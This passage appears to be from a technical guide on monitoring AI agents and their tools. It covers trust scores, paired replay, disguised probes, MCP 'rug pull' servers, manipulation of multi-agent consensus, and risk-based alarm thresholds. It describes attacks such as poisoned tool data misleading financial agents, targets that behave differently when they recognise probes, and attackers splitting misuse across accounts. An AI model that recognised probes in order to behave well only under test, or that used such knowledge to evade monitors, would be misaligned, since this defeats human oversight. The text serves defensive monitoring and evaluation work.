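For hidden objects, SABER mainly reduces false alarms. Its large gain is in detecting invented objects, which MATE has trouble detecting because it counts the attacker's own reports as evidence that the object exists. When Liu and colleagues let SABER count the assessed vehicle's reports in the same way, it detected none of the invented objects at its usual threshold. MATE still did worse than SABER when it was made more sensitive. With penalties four times as strong, MATE caught 36% of the attackers who invented objects but flagged 32% of the honest vehicles.

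An attack that lasts one or two frames may end before SABER's CUSUM reaches its threshold, and an attacker who keeps switching targets spreads the evidence over many pairs. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed place, SABER may be unable to tell whether that vehicle or the attacker is sending false data.

For language-model agents, the harder requirement is having more than one witness to the same fact. Two vehicles can observe the same stretch of road, but often only one tool holds a customer's balance. Replies also come as free text, so the operator has to extract the claims and match those about the same subject before comparing them. A trust history doesn't help with claims that an agent encounters only once. The operator has to verify such a claim before the agent acts on it, for example by checking a supplier's bank details against an approved list.

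*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks every message between agents using only a language model's attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. Six simple classifiers read these weights and estimate whether the message fails on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality. The system blocks the message if any one estimate passes its threshold, even if the other five don't.

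He and colleagues found that these estimates separated bad messages from good ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. They trained and tested the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages built for the purpose, in which each bad message failed in exactly one way. Real lies may fail in several ways at once, and a fluent lie about a private fact may leave no trace because the model has nothing to compare it with. The system also records how often each agent breaks each rule over a chosen period. Like any average, this record dilutes rare events, so the check on each message matters more for catching a rare lie.

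### Replaying a task with one reply changed

Some false replies do no harm because the agent ignores them. To find out whether a reply mattered, an operator can replay a recorded task, as when tracing a spike to a release, but change one tool result instead of the agent's version:

1. Run the task several times with the recorded tool results and the agent's starting memory. The differences between these runs show how much the agent varies by chance.
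2. Run it again several times with one tool result replaced, and everything else the same.
3. Compare the agent's actions and their consequences in the two sets of runs.

Before launch, the operator can replace a correct result with a false one to see how easily it misleads the agent. After an alarm, they can replace a suspect result with one from an independent source and run the agent again. Suppose the agent approves a payment in 5 of 50 runs with the independent result and in 20 of 50 with the suspect one. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so the suspect result probably affected the decision. This comparison does not establish which result is true.

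*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) used paired replay of 23-turn conversations with ten users to test financial advisers built on seven language models. At every turn, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended three to five of ten stocks, and updated a short memory of the user's preferences. The tools returned correct data in one run and presented risky stocks as safe and safe stocks as risky in the other.

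False data barely lowered the usual quality measure, which compares the agent's list with an expert ranking. The score was between 0.99 and 1.25 times its level with correct data. Yet in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, the agent recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user. The expert ranking is the same for every user, so a risky stock can score as well as a safe one even when the user has asked for low risk. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for unsuitable stocks, the score with false data fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 times its level with correct data.

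The agents made an unsuitable recommendation in 46% to 78% of turns even with correct data, so the false data did not cause all of those violations. The rate was high partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from and one bad pick was enough for a turn to count. A measure of how far each pick exceeded the user's limit is a better guide to the harm than the headline figure. With the false data, it rose by 0.13 to 0.48 points on the five-point risk scale.

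The study also shows why the repeated clean runs in step 1 matter. Wu and colleagues measured the difference between two lists of recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated a clean session, the models they ran locally gave identical lists, but lists from models behind an API differed by 0.17 to 0.23. False data produced differences of 0.27 to 0.67 across all models. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, biased headlines alone produced a difference of 0.176. Wu and colleagues call this significant, but it is within the range for API models in repeated clean sessions.

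Pairing the runs also helped locate the cause. In most turns the agent's memory was the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the current tool results. When Wu and colleagues let false data affect only the current turn and kept the memory clean, Claude's violation rate was 95%, about the same as in the full attack. In this design, checking tool data on arrival would help more than auditing the memory. An agent that carried more than a few preferences between turns might depend more on its memory.

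A simple check compares each incoming risk score with a trusted copy. It caught every full reversal of the scores but missed changes of only one risk level, which still led to unsuitable picks in 94% of turns. It also doesn't work on headlines.

Claude noticed the reversal in about five of 230 turns but still followed the false figures. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, reports that asking an agent to verify its own advice failed because the agent read the same false data again. Checking the data against one frontier model's own knowledge flagged the false figures in at least 99% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable. A warning that leaves the decision to the agent may therefore achieve nothing. The paper recommends checking suitability against a data source that the agent can't influence. An operator could then block any recommendation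 that fails the check.

*DriftGuard* (2026) applies paired runs to the effects of memory and separates changed actions from changed outcomes. It counts an action as changed if the agent picks a different tool, gives the tool different arguments, or organises its calls differently:

$$y_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{I}\left[\delta_{\text{tool}} \vee \delta_{\text{arg}} \vee \delta_{\text{exec}}\right].$$

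Each $\delta$ marks one of these differences, and $y_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if any of them occurs. A changed action may be harmless, as when an agent searches two databases in the opposite order. *DriftGuard* therefore also checks the rest of the run for consequences such as a forbidden tool call or data sent to an attacker. An operator who recorded only outcomes would miss an agent that had started to take risks but had not yet caused harm.

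### Probes that look like ordinary requests

All these checks need evidence of the target's real behaviour, which a probe does not provide if the target recognises it. Suppose a tool gives harmful replies to 4% of real requests and to none of the probes it recognises. If it recognises every probe, even 10,000 probes will produce no harmful replies. If it fails to recognise one probe in ten, 1,000 probes should produce about four harmful replies, and the chance of getting none is only about 2%. Disguising probes is therefore useful even if the target still recognises most of them, as long as the operator can tell a harmful reply from a good one.

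The best probes of this kind come from ordinary traffic. The operator can take past requests whose correct answers are known, remove private details, and send them through the same accounts, in the same format and at the same times of day as real work. Using each probe only a few times makes it harder for the target to learn to recognize that probe.

But changing the questions may also change the answers, and the operator then loses the main advantage of a fixed probe. One compromise is to build a pool of several thousand questions and draw a random sample from it each day, so that the questions vary but the mix stays the same on average. When the pool needs refreshing, the operator can replace a small part at a time and run old and new questions side by side.

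The operator can also test directly whether the target recognises probes by comparing its replies to them with its replies to similar live requests. If reviewers find errors in 20 of 2,000 probe replies and 60 of 2,000 live replies, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors. The target may be recognising the probes, or the live requests may be harder in some way that the operator didn't account for when matching them. In either case, the probe results are not a reliable measure of how the target behaves on live requests.

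A target can also pass every test honestly and change later. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, deal with servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Anyone can publish such a server, and its description of a tool may not match what the tool does. MCPShield checks a server at three stages:

- Before first use, it makes mock calls without real user data, and a language model judges whether the results match the description.
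- During each call, it limits which files and network addresses the tool can reach, and records what the tool does.
- After enough calls to form a baseline, it periodically compares a window of recent calls with that baseline and asks a language model whether the behaviour has drifted.

In tests with 76 malicious servers and six language models, MCPShield stopped 95% of attacks on average, while agents without it stopped 10%. The most relevant attack for drift detection is the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well at first and turns harmful later. Mock calls stopped only 2% to 55% of these, depending on the model. Monitoring during calls stopped another 35% to 58%, and the periodic comparison a further 1% to 27%. In the other five groups of attacks, the periodic comparison caught nothing because earlier stages had stopped nearly everything that MCPShield could detect.

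MCPShield wrongly rejected an average of between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the language model, although the paper's abstract describes it as avoiding false positives. For most models these rates move in steps of 5.9 percentage points, which suggests there were only about 17 harmless servers. If one server in 100 is malicious and MCPShield detects 95% of them, about 29% of its rejections would be correct with the best model and about 3% with the worst.

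The periodic comparison also has no statistical threshold, so the operator can't calculate its average run length and would have to measure false alarms on trusted servers. Zhou and colleagues flag their mock calls as mock, so an operator who adopts the method should make sure that no such flag reaches the server.

### Trust scores that keep updating

A trust score that only accumulates evidence also reacts too slowly to a rug pull. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 true replies and then only false ones. Under the simple trust formula, its score is still 0.91 after 100 false replies and falls to one half only after 1,000. If the operator instead reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 2% with each new reply, the score falls to one half after about 35 false replies.

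In a group of agents, misplaced trust can spread. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such groups with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people's opinions change in discussion. In each round, agent $i$ updates its belief $b_i$ according to

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\left[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\right].$$

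Here $s_i$ is the agent's initial belief and $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness, or how strongly it holds to that belief. The agent gives weight $\alpha_i$ to its own previous belief, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its trust in others that goes to agent $j$. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches discussions between real language models in several kinds of network.

A simple case shows how one agent can take over. Let the honest agents start with a belief of 0 in a false claim, while the attacker always holds a belief of 1. All the honest agents have the same stubbornness $\gamma$, give no extra weight to their own previous belief, and give the attacker a share $w$ of their trust. Their belief then settles at

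$$b = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,w}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,w}.$$

| Honest agents | Stubbornness $\gamma$ | Trust in the attacker $w$ | Final belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Agents with no stubbornness end up fully convinced however many of them there are, although a larger group takes longer.

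The table includes all three remedies that Abedini and colleagues derive from the model. Adding honest agents costs money, and more stubborn agents find it harder to agree, even on the truth. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer the third remedy, which is to reduce trust in the attacker. Nobody knows in advance which agent that is, so their defence adjusts trust during the discussion. They report that it limits manipulation, even by attackers who adapt to it, while the group continues to cooperate well.

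The operator should base trust on claims that someone has checked, not on agreement with the majority, because an agent that refuses to change its answer may be an attacker or may be the only one that is right. The operator also has to decide how quickly a target can regain trust. If evidence for and against a target fades at the same rate, a tool caught giving false replies can restore its score with a few dozen true ones. SABER is stricter. It keeps a separate score on the disputed object until the vehicle's reports about that object consistently agree with what others see, so true reports about other objects don't help.

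## Using lower thresholds for high-risk callers

An operator can grade an agent's callers as well as its tools. Callers are the users, accounts or other agents that send the agent requests. The operator may want to raise an alarm on less evidence for some callers than for others, for either of two reasons. Some callers are more likely to misuse the agent, for example because reviewers have already confirmed misuse on the same account. Others are no more likely to misuse it, but they have access that would let a missed case do far more harm.

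OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how these reasons differ. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get full use of the model's hacking abilities, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to monitor the model's performance in this group before widening access. These callers are among the least likely to attack anyone, but a thief who took over one of their accounts could do more damage than almost any other user.

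### Weighing misses against false alarms

Likelihood and cost both enter a simple rule for setting the threshold. Let $p$ be the share of a caller's sessions that are bad, as estimated before anyone looks at the score. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a miss. For a session with score $z$, an alarm has an expected cost of $P(\text{good} \mid z)\,c_F$, and silence has an expected cost of $P(\text{bad} \mid z)\,c_M$. The operator should raise an alarm when silence costs more:

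$$P(\text{bad} \mid z)\,c_M > P(\text{good} \mid z)\,c_F.$$

By Bayes' theorem, the two probabilities are in the ratio $p f_1(z)$ to $(1-p) f_0(z)$, where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the distributions of scores in bad and good sessions. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} > \frac{(1-p)\,c_F}{p\,c_M}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which CUSUM adds up. The right side is the threshold, which falls when misuse becomes more likely or a miss becomes more harmful.

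Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and misuse raises the mean from 0 to 2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then $2z - 2$, so the alarm threshold for the score itself is

$$z^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{(1-p)\,c_F}{p\,c_M}.$$

The table applies this to three kinds of caller.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Good sessions flagged | Bad sessions caught | Alerts that are correct |
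|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 50 | 3.3 | 0.05% | 10% | 1 in 26 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 1 in 940 |

A hundredfold rise in either the rate of misuse or the harm from missing it lowers the threshold from 3.3 to 1.0. When misuse is common, one alert in ten is correct, and a reviewer has some reason to suspect the caller. Nearly every alert is false if the threshold is lower only because the caller has powerful access, so the reviewer should treat those alerts as routine checks. A threshold of 1.0 also flags 16% of all good sessions, so it may be less work to require approval for the few actions that could do the most damage.

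Rough inputs are enough because the threshold depends on their logarithms. An error of a factor of two in $p$ moves the threshold by about 0.35 standard deviations, and a factor of ten moves it by about 1.15. Deciding what to include in the costs is harder than estimating them. $c_M$ should include only the harm that an alarm would prevent. If an agent can transfer the money before anyone reads the alert, a lower threshold achieves little unless the alarm also pauses the transfer. $c_F$ should include the caller's interrupted work as well as the reviewer's time.

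The harm done by a false alarm, $c_F$, therefore depends on what the alarm does. If wrongly blocking a session does 20 times as much harm as quietly reviewing it, the threshold for blocking should be 1.5 standard deviations higher than the threshold for review. A vetted caller with powerful access may reasonably have a high threshold for blocking and a low one for review.

The rule evaluates one session at a time. The operator still has to set a CUSUM's threshold from clean data, but can accept a higher false-alarm rate for riskier callers.

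### A day of 10,000 sessions

In this example, an agent handles 10,000 sessions a day. High-risk callers account for 500 sessions, 10 of them bad, and everyone else accounts for 9,500, 2 of them bad. Misuse again raises the score by two standard deviations, and a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms. The last column of the table shows the combined harm from misses and false alarms.

| Threshold | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
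|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 1.9 | 13 | 518 |
| 2 for high-risk callers, 3 for others | 5.3 | 24 | 358 |
| 2 for everyone | 6.0 | 227 | 527 |
| 1.0 for high-risk callers, 3.3 for others | 8.6 | 84 | 252 |

Lowering the threshold only for high-risk callers catches 3.4 more bad sessions and adds 11 false alarms, or about three for each extra catch. Lowering it for everyone else as well catches another 0.7 but adds 203 false alarms, or about 300 for each extra catch. Because a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms, this second change does more harm than good, and using the lower threshold for everyone is slightly worse overall than using three sigma for everyone.

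Part of the improvement comes from raising more alarms. For a fairer comparison, the operator can use a single threshold of 2.82 for all callers, which also gives 24 false alarms a day. This catches 2.5 bad sessions, compared with 5.3 when thresholds depend on the risk labels, so the labels roughly double the number of catches.

The last row uses the thresholds from the cost rule and has the lowest total cost, but it produces about 93 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per review, those take 31 hours of work, compared with about 10 hours for the second row. In a small team, the ninetieth false alarm does much more harm than the first because it delays the review of everything behind it, but the rule gives both the same cost. The operator can raise $c_F$ until the available staff can review the expected number of alerts.

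### When the caller's normal behaviour is different

A caller can produce unusual scores simply because it does unusual work. The same problem arises in monitoring surgeons, because some operate on much sicker patients than others. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) deals with this by adjusting the expected death rate for each patient while keeping the alarm threshold the same.

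They used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, after which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They fitted a model to the first two years that predicts each patient's risk of death from a score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and similar factors. The predictions ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The chart then tests whether the odds of death have doubled. If $q_t$ is the predicted risk for patient $t$, the chart adds

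$$W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{2}{1+q_t} & \text{if the patient dies,} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1}{1+q_t} & \text{if the patient survives.} \end{cases}$$

As with an ordinary CUSUM, the sum never falls below zero. The death of one of the lowest-risk patients adds 0.67, while survival subtracts only 0.024 because it was expected. For a patient with a predicted risk of about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

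Without this adjustment, the charts gave misleading results for two groups of cases. Trainee surgeons were given easier cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly wrong. The trainees' death rate was just 2.5%, and the unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that they were doing better than their colleagues. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled poor performance at the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment. At the chosen threshold, the adjusted chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at this centre. It would detect a doubling of the odds of death after 215 patients on average, compared with 485 for a chart that added up actual deaths minus expected deaths.

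The same formula applies to an agent's callers. Suppose a filter blocks at least one tool call in 2% of ordinary sessions, but in 30% of sessions run by an approved security tester, whose job is to try things that look like attacks.

| Caller | Expected share of sessions with a blocked call | Score if a call is blocked | Score if none is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
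| Security tester | 30% | +0.43 | −0.26 |

If the operator used the ordinary scores for the tester, the sum would climb by about 0.19 per session, and a chart with a threshold of 4.5 would raise an alarm after about 24 sessions of normal work. With the tester's own scores, the sum tends to fall back to zero unless the share of sessions with blocked calls rises well above 30%.

The operator should change the expected rate when a caller's legitimate work looks unusual, and lower the threshold when misuse is more likely or would do more harm. The security tester may need both changes, because its normal scores are high and its access is dangerous. Lowering the threshold alone would flag too much of its legitimate work. If its normal scores average one standard deviation above everyone else's, a two-sigma threshold flags 16% of its legitimate sessions instead of 2.3%.

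But risk adjustment creates a loophole. Steiner and colleagues warn that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's own judgement, such as how difficult the patient's arteries are to operate on. A surgeon who exaggerates them, even unwittingly, will always seem to do better than predicted. A caller could likewise explain away misuse by declaring that its work is security testing. Learning the expected rate from the caller's own history has a similar flaw, because any past misuse would count as normal. Estimating the rate from verified callers who do the same work is safer. *Debate*, a later paper on surgical monitoring, states that the risk model is in place before monitoring starts and comes from published work or an earlier study.

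### What reviewers find

Snowflake, a data platform company, has published figures on how much of this legitimate but suspicious-looking activity its own detector flagged. The detector reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and looks for cyber misuse. Snowflake ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions.

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
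| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Reviewers had to clear about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed case. Even if every unresolved session were a real detection, the confirmed share would be only 8%. Snowflake does not present these results as production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it could not measure how many bad sessions the detector missed.

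If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, it is worth raising an alarm whenever the probability of misuse is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The average Snowflake flag, with a 3.4% chance of being correct, was therefore worth reviewing. But the flags nearest the threshold, which are the ones a different threshold would add or remove, may have been correct far less often than the average.

A higher threshold might not have removed many of the authorised sessions. Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks, but used the same techniques as an attack. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence and the technique involved were "poor substitutes for context". The company now plans to give reviewers evidence about ownership, authorisation and the scope of the request before a case is escalated. An operator with that evidence can also use it to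 set the expected rate for each caller.

### When the risk label is wrong

Risk labels are often guesses. In the 10,000-session example, a label assigned at random would put only 0.6 bad sessions in the high-risk group. Lowering that group's threshold from three sigma to two would add 11 false alarms and 0.2 catches, or about 52 false alarms for each extra catch, slightly too many to justify the change.

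The labels don't have to be much better than random, though. The lower threshold saves the operator money as long as more than about 0.13% of the group's sessions are bad, and in the example the true share is 2%. Rough labels can therefore save money and still be badly unfair to individuals. An operator should record the evidence for each label, let the label expire unless somebody renews it, and give the caller a way to challenge it.

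An attacker may also use an account that the operator considers low-risk. If all 12 bad sessions in the example came from such accounts, the thresholds of two and three sigma would catch 1.9 of them, the same number as three sigma for everyone, so the 11 extra false alarms would bring no extra detections. The thresholds of 1.0 and 3.3 would catch only 1.2, because they loosen the threshold for low-risk accounts. If attackers can choose their accounts, it is safer to leave the ordinary threshold unchanged and find extra review time for the high-risk group.

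The operator can also look for misuse that is not visible in any single account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts. When a group reaches a set threshold, a language model examines the conversations together. The researchers tested the monitor by hiding attacks in simulated traffic that was mostly harmless coding sessions. This approach depends on linking the attacker's accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) found that no defence it tested both kept false blocks within set limits and robustly reduced successful attacks when a service could not link some of an attacker's identities.

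### Callers with little history

Most callers will never produce enough data to estimate their individual rates of misuse. A caller whose true rate is 2% has a 67% chance of showing no misuse in 20 sessions, so 20 clean sessions are only weak evidence that a caller's rate is 0.02% rather than 2%.

The operator can start from the group's rate and let the caller's own record change it gradually. Suppose the group's rate is 2% and the operator gives it the weight of 100 sessions, as if the caller had already had 100 sessions with 2 bad ones. After 20 clean sessions, the estimate falls to 2/120, or 1.7%. If one of the 20 is bad, it rises to 3/120, or 2.5%. If a miss again counts as much as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1.08 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. This prevents large swings based on a few sessions, but a reliable newcomer is judged largely by the group's rate for a long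 time. A confirmed serious attack still justifies restricting the account at once, whatever the estimated rate.

### Who bears the false alarms

In the 10,000-session example, the threshold is two sigma for high-risk callers and three for others, so a good session is 17 times as likely to trigger a false alarm if the caller is high-risk. An innocent high-risk caller with 20 sessions in a month has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 2.7% for an innocent ordinary caller. With the cost rule's threshold of 1.0, the high-risk caller's chance rises to 97%. An operator who counts only the reviewer's time in $c_F$ will find this acceptable, because $c_F$ then leaves out the harm to the caller.

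How much an alarm harms a caller depends on the response. If a reviewer reads the session and closes the case, the caller loses only some privacy, but suspending an account can stop a company's work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its models when suspicious activity exceeds defined thresholds. If a business customer sends a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may withdraw access for just one of them, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of one user. Customers can contact support if they think the decision was wrong and need access back before a seven-day period ends.

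Callers who use the agent heavily also trigger more false alarms. At three sigma, an innocent caller with 100 sessions a day triggers one about every week, while a caller with one session a day triggers one about every two years. In *Inspecting the quality of care* (2023), Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared 71 Dutch hospitals that perform bowel cancer surgery. They argue that each hospital needs its own threshold because hospitals treat different numbers of patients. Analysts usually find such thresholds by simulation, and chance variation in the simulation can favour one hospital over another. They propose a procedure meant to remove that unfairness.

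An agent's operator has to decide whether to equalise the false-alarm rate per session or the number of false alarms per caller each year. Equal rates per session suit the cost rule and are reasonable if an alarm leads only to a quick review. If an alarm suspends the account, it may be fairer to equalise the yearly number per caller. Heavy users then need higher thresholds, so the operator will miss more of their bad sessions.

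### Scrutiny that confirms itself

An operator that watches a group more closely will find more misuse there, and may take this as proof that the group deserved the attention. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 sessions, of which 5 are bad. The operator uses a two-sigma threshold for A and a three-sigma threshold for B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 5 | 5 |
| Bad sessions caught | 2.5 | 0.8 |
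| False alarms | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| All flags | 25.1 | 2.1 |

An operator will conclude that group A misbehaves three times as often if they count confirmed cases, or 12 times as often if they count flags. Using either figure to update $p$ lowers group A's threshold again and widens the apparent gap.

Flags should therefore never count as evidence about $p$. Confirmed cases can count if the operator divides their number by the probability of detection. In the example, 2.5 divided by 0.50 and 0.8 divided by 0.16 both give 5. But calculating that probability requires knowing how far misuse moves the score, which the operator can rarely measure well.

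The alternative is to review a random sample of sessions from each group, whatever their scores. This doesn't depend on the detector, but it is slow. To find one bad session, reviewers have to read 200 on average when 0.5% of sessions are bad, and 5,000 when 0.02% are. The audit can show whether the high-risk group has a high rate, but it will give only a rough estimate for everyone else.

### Rules in use and the missing test

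OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that its model already refuses a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI has also widened the context it uses to monitor these users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to adjust its refusal boundary in this way. It also describes stricter limits in some areas for users under 18, where the concern is harm to the caller.

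Lowering the alarm threshold for an account gets it reviewed sooner without changing the model's behavior, as a stricter refusal boundary would. An operator who monitors refusals and uses both measures can get false alarms, because an account's refusals will rise the day it moves to the stricter boundary, even if its requests stay the same. The operator needs a separate baseline for such accounts.

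OpenAI's approach has changed as its models have improved. *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, describes a system that sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. At that time, OpenAI planned to switch from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases, partly because its programme for verified users would not suit everyone. For Astra, OpenAI also uses account risk, and it warns that its safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

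Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives security professionals fewer interruptions from the company's safety classifiers but supervises them more closely. Those who pass a check of their identity and work can apply for one of three levels of access, with stricter security requirements at each level. By default, Anthropic keeps the data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. This resembles combining a high threshold for blocking with a low one for review, although Anthropic does not describe it in those terms. Eligibility depends partly on an organisation's legal environment and customers, so some honest applicants will be turned away for reasons they can't change.

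These rules are consistent with the cost argument but are not evidence that it works. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is for the whole model, so it doesn't show what the stricter boundary adds for high-risk accounts.

There appears to be no published test comparing AI agent alarm thresholds set by each caller's risk of misuse with a single threshold for everyone, although one may exist. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) already applies this idea to information access, giving each user a trust score and using an adjustable threshold to decide how much sensitive information the user may see.

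The closest test is *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which sets limits according to how vulnerable the user is. Advice to take a painkiller may be harmless for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone on blood thinners. The system builds a profile from the user's chat history, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and decides whether to allow it, allow it with safeguards, or refuse it. It also keeps a record of recent violations, which can make it more cautious. The researchers wrote 132 test cases by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them to about 2,900. Four experts rated the intended decision as high quality in 86% of a sample of 200. The researchers report that the system significantly outperformed two existing guardrails that treat all users alike. But their benchmark tests whether one request suits one user, so it doesn't measure how many attackers a lower alarm threshold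 would catch or how many innocent callers it would flag.

In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested trust scores for agents that write to a shared memory. The system uses the same threshold for every agent and blocks any whose score falls below 0.3. In simulations with ten agents, honest agents ended with a score of about 0.95 and a constant poisoner with 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote false content for another 100 fell from 0.90 to 0.25. Its score reacted slowly, as the simple trust score does. If each false write carried equal weight, the score would have fallen below 0.3 only after about 77 of them.

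*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for monitoring language models and found that a single calibrated threshold was simple and effective, though the quality of the underlying signal limited its performance. To justify separate thresholds, an operator should therefore compare them with a single threshold that produces the same number of alerts.

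## Testing a detector before relying on it

Every part of a detector needs the comparison that separate thresholds for callers need, against a simpler method that raises equally many alerts. A full test has six steps:

1. Hold out clean periods that played no part in choosing the score, the baseline or the threshold.
2. Fix the threshold in advance, along with a deadline after which a change counts as missed.
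3. Run the detector on the held-out periods and count the false alarms.
4. Inject changes of known size and shape into copies of those periods, at random times.
5. Replay legitimate updates, such as a new model or a new product.
6. Run a simple alternative on the same data at the same false-alarm rate, and report each detector's delay as well as the share of changes it catches.

If an operator tries 20 thresholds on the test data and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. If the first result is poor, the operator can change the threshold, but then needs new held-out data to test it.

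The results should report alarms after legitimate updates separately, because the detector has found a real change but not a fault. The operator should still record how often such updates trigger the detector and how long the alarms last, because staff will have to deal with them.

### Injecting changes of known size

An operator can create a step by replacing a fixed share of clean replies with bad ones, and a ramp by raising that share gradually. Repeating the test with shares of 1%, 5% and 20% gives a rough idea of the smallest change the detector can catch. Altering the recorded numbers directly, as Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj did with their simulated vectors, is quicker but tests only the statistics. The operator has to change the replies themselves to find out whether bad ones affect the score.

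Injected faults can also be too easy to spot. If all the bad replies come from a different model, the detector may react to that model's style. To check, the operator can inject harmless replies produced in the same way. If the detector flags those too, it is probably reacting to the method of injection. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that audit agents, gives weight to synthetic faults only if they pass an admissibility test. Its test sets are small, so it reports every comparison as a difference with a 95% interval.

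### How many clean episodes are enough

A detector that raises no false alarms in a short test may still raise many in use. If the true probability of a false alarm in one episode is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean episodes, none with an alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
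|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For an agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day, a rate of 3% would mean 30 false alarms a day. One false alarm in the 100 test episodes would raise the upper bound on the rate to 4.7%.

Some guarantees require fewer runs but are weaker. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that help maintain machinery, calibrates thresholds on whole runs and requires at least 19 of them for a 5% false-alarm limit. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score in 19 comparable clean runs, the next run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. This limit is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a threshold set from one small sample may produce more false alarms. The method didn't apply to one of the paper's datasets, which had only two suitable runs.

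The episodes also have to be independent and resemble future traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which studies drift in safety classifiers, compared several monitors and allowed each a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream. One monitor accumulated evidence from low-confidence results, which made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of later traffic without drift. That small difference was enough to trigger an alarm on all 90 drift-free test streams. The 90 were variations on one stream, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate periods would be. But the result shows why an operator has to measure each detector's false-alarm rate on later data, rather than assume that detectors with the same nominal limit have the same real rate.

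### Curves and delays

Accuracy, the share of episodes that a detector classifies correctly, can be misleading when drift is rare. If 1% of episodes contain drift, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

An F1 score can also mislead on its own. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for agents stuck in loops. In runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, 85.9% of the monitor's alerts were correct and it caught 95.5% of failures, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two figures) of 0.904. The paper also reports a lift of 1.02, which normally means that a flagged run was only 1.02 times as likely to fail as an average run. If so, about 84% of all runs failed, and flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score of 0.91.

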